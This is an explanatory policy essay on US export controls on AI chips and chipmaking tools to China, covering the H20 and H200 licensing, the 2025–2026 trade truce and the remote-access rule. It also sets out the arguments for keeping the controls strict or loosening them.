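# Whether US leads in semiconductors and AI would survive looser export controls on China

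## The technologies, the export controls and what was loosened

Semiconductors, or chips, are pieces of silicon that carry billions of microscopic switches. Modern artificial intelligence (AI) runs on very large numbers of these chips. Developers train an AI model by passing text, images and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, then run the finished model whenever somebody uses it. Both training and running a model require compute, the processing capacity of the available chips. American companies design the most powerful AI chips and train most frontier models, which are models at or near the highest capability of their time. Chinese companies are the nearest rivals, and for years they built their models largely on American chips.

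In October 2022 the US government began to close off that supply with export controls, legal rules that forbid selling a product or technology abroad or require a government licence to do so. Later rules covered more chips, machines and companies, though *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the expansion as coming "in fits and starts". Policy has been even less steady since 2025. The Trump administration has licensed some AI chips for China while bargaining over tariffs, farm goods and minerals, and in November 2026 it tightened the rules in another area.

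That history raises the question of whether American leads in chips and AI would survive further loosening, and what it would take to restore a lead once lost. Loosening here means any relaxation of the controls or their enforcement, including licences granted as part of a diplomatic bargain. Such measures fall under competition policy in the sense of strategic rivalry between states, rather than antitrust law, which is what economists usually mean by the phrase.

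### From a chip design to an AI model

The H200, a processor that Nvidia began selling in 2024, is a good example to follow through the supply chain because it is the main chip affected by the looser export controls.

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the H200 but owns no chip factories. Its engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software, and nearly all such software comes from Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and a division of Germany's Siemens. The US lead in design is large. Nvidia's main competitors, AMD and Google, are also American. Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, so customers who switch to another brand of chip have to rework their code. China's strongest designer is Huawei, which sells a line of AI processors called Ascend.

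The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. TSMC in Taiwan makes the H200 and nearly every other leading AI processor. Manufacturers name each generation of their technology, called a process node, in nanometres. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more switches into the same area, though the number no longer measures any actual part of the chip. TSMC makes the H200 with its 5-nanometre family of processes and has since moved on to 3 and 2 nanometres. SMIC, China's largest foundry, has made Huawei's processors with roughly 7-nanometre technology. The American lead in AI chips therefore depends partly on Taiwan, because it combines American design with manufacturing that the United States has only begun to reproduce at home.

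A foundry builds chips layer by layer on a silicon disc called a wafer. A lithography machine projects each layer's pattern onto a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then etch the pattern into the material below, deposit new material and inspect the result. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. EUV machines are the narrowest chokepoint in the supply chain because only ASML, a Dutch company, sells them commercially. The Dutch government has not let ASML ship them to China.

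SMIC relies on an older kind of lithography machine, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. It can still print very fine lines by splitting one layer's pattern across several exposures. But every extra exposure takes time and must line up with the last, which raises cost and tends to lower the yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. Chipmaking also depends on machines for etching, deposition and inspection, where Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan hold strong positions.

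Manufacturers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside a fast processor so that it spends less time waiting for data. HBM consists of memory chips stacked vertically, with thousands of connections running through them. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply almost all of it. CXMT, the main Chinese maker of DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM, entered the HBM business much later. TSMC packages the H200 by mounting its processor and memory stacks on a shared slice of silicon, a method it calls CoWoS. Shortages of CoWoS capacity have at times limited how many AI chips Nvidia could sell.

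Server makers put eight H200s into a typical machine, and data-centre operators connect large numbers of these machines. No single firm is a chokepoint at this stage. The scarce inputs are money, electricity and sites, and American companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta own many of the largest data centres. A data centre can be far from its users, so a developer in Beijing can rent time on chips in Malaysia over the internet without importing any.

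AI models are the last product in the chain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the American leaders, while DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the best-known Chinese developers. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. By contrast, a company that obtains a lithography machine still has to learn how to make chips with it.

China has a chokepoint of its own in raw materials, at the start of the supply chain. Chinese plants refine about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets, including those in the motors of chipmaking machines. China also produces nearly all newly refined gallium, a metal used in some radio and power chips. The United States is spending heavily to rebuild its rare-earth production, but for now each country can interrupt supplies that the other needs.

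### Four ways to measure a lead

People who disagree about whether the American lead over China is shrinking are often measuring different gaps.

The simplest measure of a lead is the number of months a rival takes to match the leader's result. It suits AI models because developers report scores on common tests, so an observer can compare when each model reached a given score. For chips, engineers more often compare performance per chip. By the measure that US regulators use, an H200 has nearly seven times the processing performance of the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

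Neither figure measures a country's total compute. A country with weaker chips can make more of them and link them together, as Huawei does when it combines hundreds of Ascend processors into one system, though this uses more electricity. The usual measure of total output is the compute ratio, which is US compute divided by Chinese compute for chips made in a given year. Suppose American buyers receive chips worth 10 units of compute and China makes 1 unit of its own, so the ratio is 10. If China then imports 1 unit, the ratio drops to 5 if that unit comes from extra production and to 4.5 if it comes out of American orders, even though Chinese factories have not improved in either case.

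The gap in production cost is the hardest for outsiders to see. A foundry with poor yield may match the performance of a competitor's chip and still lose money on every one it sells, and a government can cover such losses for years. So a country may catch up in performance but remain far behind in supplying chips at a price that other buyers would pay.

The effects of looser controls depend on what China can then buy. Finished processors add to its compute once installed and may shorten Chinese models' lag, but they do not directly improve SMIC's chips. Chipmaking tools add no compute at first, but they can raise output and lower costs for as long as they last.

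### The chips in question

US regulators rate processors by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. The H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (990 × 16). A chip can usually run twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying by bit length keeps its TPP about the same whichever speed its maker advertises.

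| Chip | TPP, approximate | HBM | Memory bandwidth | US licensing policy for buyers in China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB per second | Licence required since April 2025; below the H200 limits |
| H200 | 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB per second | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | Up to 192 GB | 8 TB per second | Presumption of denial |

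The H20 has less than a sixth of the H200's TPP, but its memory delivers data more than four-fifths as fast. Training a model depends heavily on arithmetic, while running one for users often depends more on memory speed, so the H20 is better at running models than its TPP suggests. The B200 is well ahead of both and belongs to Blackwell, the generation of processors after the H200's.

### How the controls work

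The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the export controls. Their effect depends heavily on how BIS reviews licence applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence by default. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application individually, with no guarantee of approval.

BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies to which exporters may not send certain goods without a licence. Its foreign direct product rules extend US jurisdiction to goods that companies make abroad with American technology, so a US regulation can bind TSMC in Taiwan. China has its own licensing system for minerals. The table includes the Chinese measures because the two governments have increasingly bargained over the two sets of controls together.

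| Date | Measure | Terms | Direction and standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First US controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools | Licences for the strongest processors, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, and for equipment going to advanced chip factories in China | Tightening; the basis of later rules |
| 17 October 2023 | US extension to more chips | Limits on TPP and on TPP per unit of chip area; new names on the Entity List | Tightening; review policy since eased for the H200 and weaker chips |
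| 2 December 2024 | US controls on HBM and more tools | Licences for HBM and further equipment; new foreign direct product rules | Tightening |
| 3 December 2024 | Chinese ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | Stricter checks on graphite as well | Tightening; suspension runs into January 2027 |
| 15 January 2025 | US AI Diffusion Rule | Worldwide licensing of AI chips, with controls on some model weights | Never enforced; BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026 |
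| 4 April 2025 | Chinese licences for seven rare earths | Exporters need approval for each metal and for magnets containing it | Tightening; separate from the controls of October 2025 |
| April 2025 | US stop on the H20 | New licence requirement | Tightening; the administration reversed course that summer |
| July and August 2025 | Release of the H20 | Licences in return for 15% of Nvidia's revenue from the sales | Loosening |
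| 30 September 2025 | US affiliates rule | Entity List limits extend to companies that listed firms own by half or more | Tightening; suspension runs to 10 January 2027 |
| 9 October 2025 | Chinese rare-earth controls | Chinese licences even for some foreign-made goods, if Chinese rare earths make up 0.1% of their value | Tightening; China suspended them for a year under the truce |
| 30 October 2025 | Truce of Busan, South Korea | Both governments hold back recent measures for a year | Loosening on both sides; now runs to 10 January 2027 |
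| 8 December 2025 | US decision on the H200 | President Trump allows sales to approved Chinese buyers, with 25% for the US government | Loosening |
| 13 January 2026 | H200 rule, in force from 15 January | Case-by-case review, subject to performance limits, a volume cap and testing | Loosening |
| August 2026 | Chinese import licences for the H200 | Case-by-case approval by Chinese authorities | Limited opening on the Chinese side |
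| September 2026 | Second Trump–Xi meeting of the year, in Washington | Two more months of truce | Extension of existing loosening |
| 19 November 2026 | US rule on remote access | Licences for data centres abroad that supply much compute to Chinese companies | Tightening |

Nvidia worked around the 2022 export controls with the A800 and H800, versions of its chips with slower chip-to-chip connections. The October 2023 rules also restricted those chips, and Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit just under the new thresholds. In October 2023, BIS also put two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, on the Entity List and required foundries to obtain a licence before sending them chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

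*Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is, even if the chips go to an office outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repeated this in guidance of 31 May 2026. Some confusion was understandable, because BIS had announced a year earlier that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. That rule, which BIS published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last days of the Biden administration, would have sorted countries into tiers and controlled the weights of certain closed models for the first time.

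### The terms for the H20 and H200

The US government began charging for permission to export with Nvidia's H20 chip. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed licences for the H20, which the company had designed to be exempt. By August Nvidia had the licences and had agreed to give the government 15% of the proceeds. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the 25% charge on the H200 is an import tariff instead. The government collects it when the chips, which come from Taiwan, pass through the United States for required testing.

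Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X are under both limits. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both.

The applicant must also certify that several other conditions are met. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers for use in the United States. Exports may not delay any American order or take foundry capacity away from chips of the same or a newer generation that American users want. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample from every shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers, and the exporter must list remote users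 in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

The rule eases the review only for exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants the same chips for a subsidiary in Singapore, for example, still faces a presumption of denial. Chinese officials have set conditions that are in tension with this limit. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August but must keep most of their US-licensed allowance outside the mainland.

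US approval has therefore not led to large deliveries. A Commerce Department official told Congress in July 2026 that exports of Nvidia's H200 chip had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By mid-November, Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

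### The truce and its deadlines

The affiliates rule of September 2025 was meant to stop companies on the Entity List from buying through unlisted subsidiaries. It would have covered every company at least half owned by listed firms, a very large number of businesses that no official had examined individually. Within two weeks, China announced its rare-earth controls, claiming the same kind of reach beyond its borders as the US does under its foreign direct product rules. China also singled out uses in advanced chips for case-by-case review.

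Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Busan on 30 October 2025 and agreed to suspend some export controls. BIS suspended the affiliates rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). China suspended its October controls and its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

The two presidents met twice in 2026. On the eve of their September talks in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would continue to 10 January 2027 so that the governments could explore "a bigger deal" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). The summit produced an American coal deal, plans for communication on AI and an agreement to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods (The Straits Times, *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks*, 2026). Chip controls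 were one item in a bargain that also covered soybeans and coal.

Both sides put the extension into effect in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the affiliates rule on hold through 10 January. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reports that China announced its own extension on 9 November, the day before the truce was due to expire, and that a third Trump–Xi meeting was expected at the Asia-Pacific summit that month. China's extension covers additional tariffs, port fees, export controls on 16 American entities and measures against 11 more companies, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) in the state newspaper *Global Times*. Later in November, China also extended the minerals suspension by two months, along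 with its pause on stricter checks for some graphite shipments, according to International Business Times' *China Gives US Chipmakers Two-Month Lifeline* (2026).

These steps left all the existing rules on the books, including the affiliates rule and the suspended Chinese controls. Either government can let its suspension lapse in January.

### The rule on remote access

Until November 2026 the controls dealt mainly with where a chip went and who owned it, so a Chinese developer could rent a restricted chip from a foreign company's data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new rule is meant to close that route and that the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted it. (An executive order made "Super Intelligence" the US government's official term for artificial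 intelligence.) The rule took effect on 19 November.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, if the exporter knows that the centre will supply a significant volume of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This includes companies whose parents are headquartered there. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP in total, at one site or across several that work as a unit. At the ratings above, that equals about 760 H200s or a little over 330 B200s, far fewer than a large training run uses.

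The requirement also applies to data centres that take on such customers after buying the chips. Operators that already served them above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show their users.

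BIS made three other changes in the same document. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Foundries and packaging firms must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI processors, and the rule removes some of the ways designers from restricted countries could show otherwise. BIS also rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had never enforced.

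### What stayed under control

The loosening covers only finished processors up to a stated performance. Blackwell chips remain under a presumption of denial, and neither the H200 rule nor the changes of November 2026 relax the controls on chipmaking tools. Those controls date from 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security added to them in December 2024 to impair China's ability to make advanced chips. Terms tightened for some foreign manufacturers at the end of 2025, when Samsung and SK hynix, which run memory factories in China, lost their standing permission to bring in American tools. They now depend on annual licences.

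HBM is a partial exception. Chinese processor designers cannot freely buy the memory separately, but every H200 that reaches China contains 141 gigabytes of it. Because the affiliates rule is paused until January, a subsidiary that is not itself on the Entity List can also buy some tools and parts without the licence its listed parent would need, although the separate controls on advanced chip factories still apply to it.

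## The case for keeping controls strict

Supporters of strict controls think the United States is giving up an advantage it will need for a long time. Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* (2026) that the administration may be "sacrificing long-term technological advantage for short-term bilateral stability". In *The Tech High Ground* (2026), Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser when the first chip controls came in, describes relaxing the controls as "voluntarily surrendering one of the most decisive advantages" that America and its allies have.

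The people on this side do not all want the same policy. Sullivan's formula is "small yard, high fence", meaning tight restrictions on a small number of technologies. Dmitri Alperovitch, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, told a House committee in April 2026 that there should be no licences for advanced AI chips to China, "period". The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, came to the same conclusion in January 2026 in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*. Their reasoning is similar enough, though, to set out as five premises:

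1. Compute is the tightest constraint on Chinese AI.
2. China cannot make enough good AI chips for itself, and will not be able to for years.
3. The Chinese government will fund its own chip industry whatever Washington does.
4. American chips therefore add to China's compute without slowing its effort to replace them.
5. It is easier to correct an error of strictness than an error of generosity.

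These are factual claims that evidence could refute, except the last, which is partly a judgement about which losses matter more. The whole argument also depends on AI being strategically important. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at CFR, granted this at the briefing *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race* (2025), saying that if AI turned out not to matter much, selling the chips "would be a logical move".

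### Chips as the bottleneck

McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit* (2025), argues that the American edge in AI "rests on one foundation: access to advanced computing power". McGuire judges that China equals or surpasses the United States in everything else, including data, research talent, algorithms and electricity. The compute needed for a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a country with a fixed supply of chips falls behind quickly.

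Much of the evidence comes from Chinese companies. DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper. In another example, from an Asia Society essay, the startup Zhipu AI had so many customers for its coding service after releasing a new model that it cut new daily sign-ups to 20% of their earlier number.

Complaints like these are weaker evidence than they look, because American companies also want more chips than Nvidia can supply. Brookings attributes the shortage at Chinese labs to limited capital as well as export controls. McGuire mostly blames the controls for the lack of spending, arguing that Chinese cloud companies invest a seventh as much in AI data centres as their American competitors because they cannot get the chips to fill them. If so, Chinese investment should jump once chips are available. The premise would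 be false if Chinese labs got plenty of chips and their models still trailed by as many months, or if they caught up while the gap in compute kept growing.

McGuire calculates that even if Huawei built twice as many chips as the highest public estimates, it would make only about 5% as much compute as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027. McGuire attributes this to a lack of advanced chipmaking tools. The premise that Chinese production lags far behind would be wrong if China made processors that matched Nvidia's current ones, and made enough of them to satisfy Chinese buyers.

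### Beijing's two tracks

Bresnick thinks the administration misreads Beijing when it hopes that sales will keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The Chinese government is building up a domestic industry while Chinese companies get hold of American chips for work that domestic ones do badly. The government recently told data-centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers and chip factories to buy half of their tools at home. Meanwhile, ByteDance and Alibaba train models on American chips in third countries. Chinese officials have reportedly told AI labs to run their finished models on domestic chips, while considering H200s for advanced research.

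Bresnick compares China's chip strategy to an investor's portfolio, in which one holding hedges against the failure of another. Chinese leaders know that Washington could cut them off at any time, even if it pauses the controls. They would therefore keep subsidising Chinese chipmakers even if American chips were plentiful, and the imports would help Chinese AI in the meantime.

There is good evidence that China's push for chip self-sufficiency predates the export controls. Sullivan points out that Chinese leaders had made a domestic chip supply chain a top priority, and spent heavily on it, before anyone contemplated the controls. In *AI and the American Dream* (2026), David Feith, a former National Security Council official, told the Senate that China came to dominate or supply for itself solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail, none of which faced comparable American controls. Looser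 controls, he said, would "subsidize" Chinese self-sufficiency.

This history shows only that Beijing began its drive for self-reliance without provocation, and the controls may still have enlarged it. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* holds that they "turbocharged" the drive, though the research firm also doubts that sales can now keep China dependent on American chips. Chinese analysts quoted by Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, expect that demand for affordable AI could speed the move to domestic chips if controls tighten. The Asia Society essay counts it as a success that the controls forced Chinese companies onto inferior hardware, but every company that switches also becomes a new customer for Huawei. If Chinese state funding or Huawei's orders fell whenever American chips became available, that would undercut the claim that Beijing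 will fund the effort regardless of the controls.

Beijing has also turned American chips away, which is strange if China is desperate for compute. In 2025 it told companies not to buy the H20, soon after Washington had allowed its export. McGuire calls the refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". Rush Doshi, a CFR colleague, noted at the briefing that Washington went on to offer the much stronger H200. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) (2025), a think tank more sympathetic to sales, thinks Beijing simply wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. If so, the earlier American ban was "achieving exactly what China wanted".

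Neither explanation fully fits Beijing's limited opening to the H200 in 2026. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), describes an open debate in China between a camp that wants to buy the best chips available and opponents who would go without them. Bresnick's account fits this mixed behaviour better than either of the simpler explanations, but it is hard to test because it would fit a refusal about as well as a purchase. The clearest evidence against it would be if Beijing dropped its quotas for domestic chips once American ones were easy to get.

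### Do sales add to China's compute?

*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), argues most explicitly that US chip exports would increase China's total computing power. Chinese chipmakers cannot meet domestic demand, so they can sell everything they produce, and imported chips would add to that output rather than replace it. Beijing's purchasing rules also protect Huawei's sales. American exports would therefore give China "advanced AI compute it has no other way to acquire". IFP estimates that unrestricted H200 sales would reduce the US advantage in compute made in 2026 from at least 21:1 to less than 7:1. According to the Asia Society essay, imports would also free some of Huawei's chips for export to other countries.

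The effect of chip sales to China depends heavily on their volume. In *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, Alasdair Phillips-Robins (2025) accepts that selling millions could upend the AI race, but argues that if sales stayed in the low hundreds of thousands, many of the chips would replace ones that Chinese developers already smuggle in or rent abroad. The licences fall between those two figures. Records released by a House committee in November 2026 show that the Commerce Department approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, which had sought 3.4 million (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026). It is unclear how many arrived, but known H200 deliveries have been small, so the loosening has hardly tested IFP's argument. If Huawei processors went unsold or SMIC production lines sat idle after a large delivery from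 Nvidia, that would count strongly against it.

### Which mistake is easier to correct

The strict side mostly leaves this premise implicit, but several of its arguments depend on it. At the CFR briefing, Jessica Brandt suggested that American companies rent compute to China instead of selling chips, because they can cut off a tenant at any stage. A chip that has reached a Chinese data centre stays there. In CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu worries that China learns from each reversal that Washington will back down under pressure, which "reduces the leverage of future controls".

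Allowing chip sales to China again may also make it harder for Washington to keep its agreements with allies to restrict chipmaking tools. McGuire recalled that allies used to ask why they should withhold the tools from China if American companies would then sell it the finished chips. They agreed to restrict tools only after the United States had restricted its own chips. Refusing a licence, by contrast, costs Nvidia some revenue, and officials can grant it the following month.

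Phillips-Robins is less worried, because the Commerce Department can limit the number of chips each licence covers and revoke the licence "with the stroke of a pen". Michael Horowitz of CFR also thinks the administration could reimpose controls if its China policy shifted. Both are right about future shipments, but revoking licences or reimposing controls would not recover chips already installed in China.

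Strict controls may also have lasting effects, which is the more serious problem for the premise. Nvidia's halt in sales to China despite US approval suggests that reopening a market takes more than an American licence. If lost customers proved harder to win back than a lost lead in compute, the same argument would favour looser controls.

### Military uses

Bresnick draws on the Georgetown centre's study of thousands of procurement documents from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The PLA sought software to identify targets, coordinate drone swarms, combine data from many sensors and advise commanders in battle. It can benefit from American chips in two ways. It can buy them, probably through third-party distributors, since Bresnick finds no indication that US companies supply it. It can also adopt models that Chinese companies trained on American hardware, and DeepSeek's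 name appears repeatedly in the documents.

The new licences make the worry more concrete because approved buyers Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. However, the Pentagon added some approved recipients to the list only after their licences had cleared.

Bresnick concedes that several military applications do not necessarily need advanced chips, especially those in computer vision, the automatic interpretation of images. Stricter controls would not endanger Chinese military AI "across the board". That is a substantial concession, because spotting targets in images is one of the PLA's most visible goals. Many of its requests are also for small sums, and smugglers can easily fill small orders. Controls probably do more to slow the training of large models that the PLA later adopts than to stop the PLA from getting chips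 itself. Little of the military argument for strict controls would remain if the PLA's language models and decision-support systems ran well on Chinese processors.

### Smuggling and other leaks

One objection to strict controls is that China gets the chips anyway. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) describes Persian Gulf companies, often backed by Chinese capital, that acquire chips which later end up with Chinese firms. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with running a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, Fortune (2026) reports. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle figure, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute.

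Bresnick agrees that the controls are "porous" and wants stronger enforcement alongside stricter rules. The Asia Society essay supports the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress that would require exporters to verify where their chips are. The essay notes that smugglers can currently get around the paperwork by relabelling shipments in a rented warehouse. Feith treats smuggling as a sign that the controls are working, since nobody would take such risks for chips they could easily do without.

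Feith's point shows that there is demand, but not that the controls keep much out. If smugglers supply a third of China's compute, the controls have withheld considerably less than the rules suggest. Smuggling is still a poor reason to license more chips unless smugglers could replace whatever Washington refused to sell, and the shortages at Chinese labs suggest that they have not. Legal sales also create enforcement problems. CFR's analysis of the H200 rule argues that the Commerce Department has few ways to prove that a Chinese cloud company has broken its promise to deny the PLA access. Under a complete ban, officials would only have to prove that the chip was in China.

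### What the delay is for

Few supporters of strict controls expect them to stop China for good. Horowitz said at the CFR briefing that export controls "generally buy you time", and Bresnick calls them "a delaying tactic that buys the Pentagon time". Bresnick accepts that strict controls would now do little to spur China's drive for self-sufficiency, which is already under way, and expects Chinese engineers to keep adapting. The benefit is that Chinese AI develops more slowly in the meantime.

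Critics reply that a delay is worthless unless the United States uses it, and supporters of strict controls largely agree. Bresnick wants the US military to protect its forces against AI-enabled surveillance, prepare for manipulated data and adopt useful AI tools faster. Sullivan would combine the controls with more federal research money, easier immigration for engineers and a national effort to rebuild manufacturing. The aim in the Asia Society essay is commercial, to establish American chips and software in other countries before Chinese chipmakers can compete there. Export controls do none of this by themselves, so a government that kept them strict but neglected research and quarrelled with its allies would waste much of the time it had gained.

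Delaying China's progress could still help the United States even if Washington doesn't use the extra time. Horowitz expects commercial competition in AI to be a marathon but thinks military competition could peak sooner. Many American military leaders believe that Xi wants to be capable of invading Taiwan by 2027. If the danger is greatest in the next few years, weaker Chinese AI during those years helps the United States. A lead in compute may also grow by itself, as Phillips-Robins explains, because more chips make better products, which earn more money for research. The objection is strongest if the danger lasts for decades and the lead does not compound.

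## The case for loosening controls

Most people who want looser controls share their opponents' aim of keeping the United States ahead in AI. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026 (PBS News, *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO*, 2026), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that the country should always have the best chips, the most chips and the first access to them. He disputed that refusing to sell to China protects that position.

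Supporters of selling to China make four arguments: sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, sales pay for American research, sales give Washington something to trade in negotiations, and denying sales only drives China to build its own technology. Different people make these arguments, which are not all compatible.

### Dependence

When the administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that China would get only Nvidia's "4th best" chip. Lutnick wanted to stay "one step ahead of what they can build" and to sell enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", according to Newsio's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick says China is only getting Nvidia’s ‘4th best’* (2025). The stack is everything an AI product runs on, from chips and programming tools to the finished model. White House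 AI adviser David Sacks put more emphasis on competition, saying that by selling older chips, "we can deprive Huawei" of part of the market, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025).

In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025), Huang explained how the dependence would work. As more Nvidia chips come into use, more developers write software for them, and the better software attracts more buyers. Huang said half the world's AI developers are in China. If they had to write for Huawei's processors instead, the same cycle would start to benefit Huawei.

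The cycle could also spread beyond China, because Chinese labs release many of the most popular open-weight models. If those models ran best on Huawei hardware, a company in India or Africa that adopted one would have a reason to buy Huawei's chips. Huang told Patel it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if a DeepSeek model came out on Huawei first.

Patel doubted that customers were so hard to lose. Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years without preventing the rise of Chinese electric cars and smartphones. Huang replied that switching computing platforms, unlike switching cars, means rewriting software, and pointed to x86 and Arm, two processor designs that have kept their customers for decades. But American AI labs do switch. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's. Huang conceded this but insisted that it takes a lot of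 work.

That work is a serious obstacle for a small firm that wants to download a model and run it immediately, but a much smaller one for ByteDance or DeepSeek, which have plenty of good engineers and a government urging them on. Zhipu's GLM-5 is a capable coding model that relies entirely on domestic chips, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026). So the dependence argument is weakest for the Chinese companies that matter most to the AI race, and stronger for the many smaller developers who build on their models.

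The argument for keeping China dependent on Nvidia was also stronger in mid-2025 than it is now. Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China* found that the vast majority of China's most advanced AI data centres still relied on Nvidia that July. By October, Huang was saying that the company's share of the Chinese market had dropped from 95% to zero (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). Lutnick may have undermined the plan by announcing it on television and so contributing to Beijing's refusal of the H20. OODA Loop, citing the Financial Times, reports that senior Chinese leaders found his remark about addiction "insulting".

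### Revenue

Designing a new generation of chips costs a company the same however many it sells, so sales in every additional market help cover that cost. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* argues that the US market alone is too small to sustain globally competitive technology firms, which need foreign sales to pay for their next generation of products. A company that loses those sales may eventually lose its technical lead too.

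Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Stratechery in May 2025 that the Chinese market was worth about $50 billion a year. When Washington blocked sales of the H20 chip to China, Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion of inventory and gave up $15 billion of sales. Nvidia spent about a tenth of its revenue on research and development in its financial year to January 2025. At that rate, $50 billion of annual Chinese sales would support roughly $5 billion of research a year.

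That is a lot of research, but Nvidia probably would not go without it. The company's net profit that year was more than five times its research budget, so it could have spent far more. And as long as American companies want more chips than Nvidia can supply, losing China costs it much less than $50 billion a year. The argument would be stronger if American demand for AI chips fell and Nvidia needed other buyers.

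The case for loosening controls is already stronger for American toolmakers such as Applied Materials. Most of the world's chip factories are in Asia, so these companies cannot easily replace Chinese customers with American ones. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo warns that the controls will "cripple" American toolmakers, and cites a New York Fed study that found significant costs for American suppliers.

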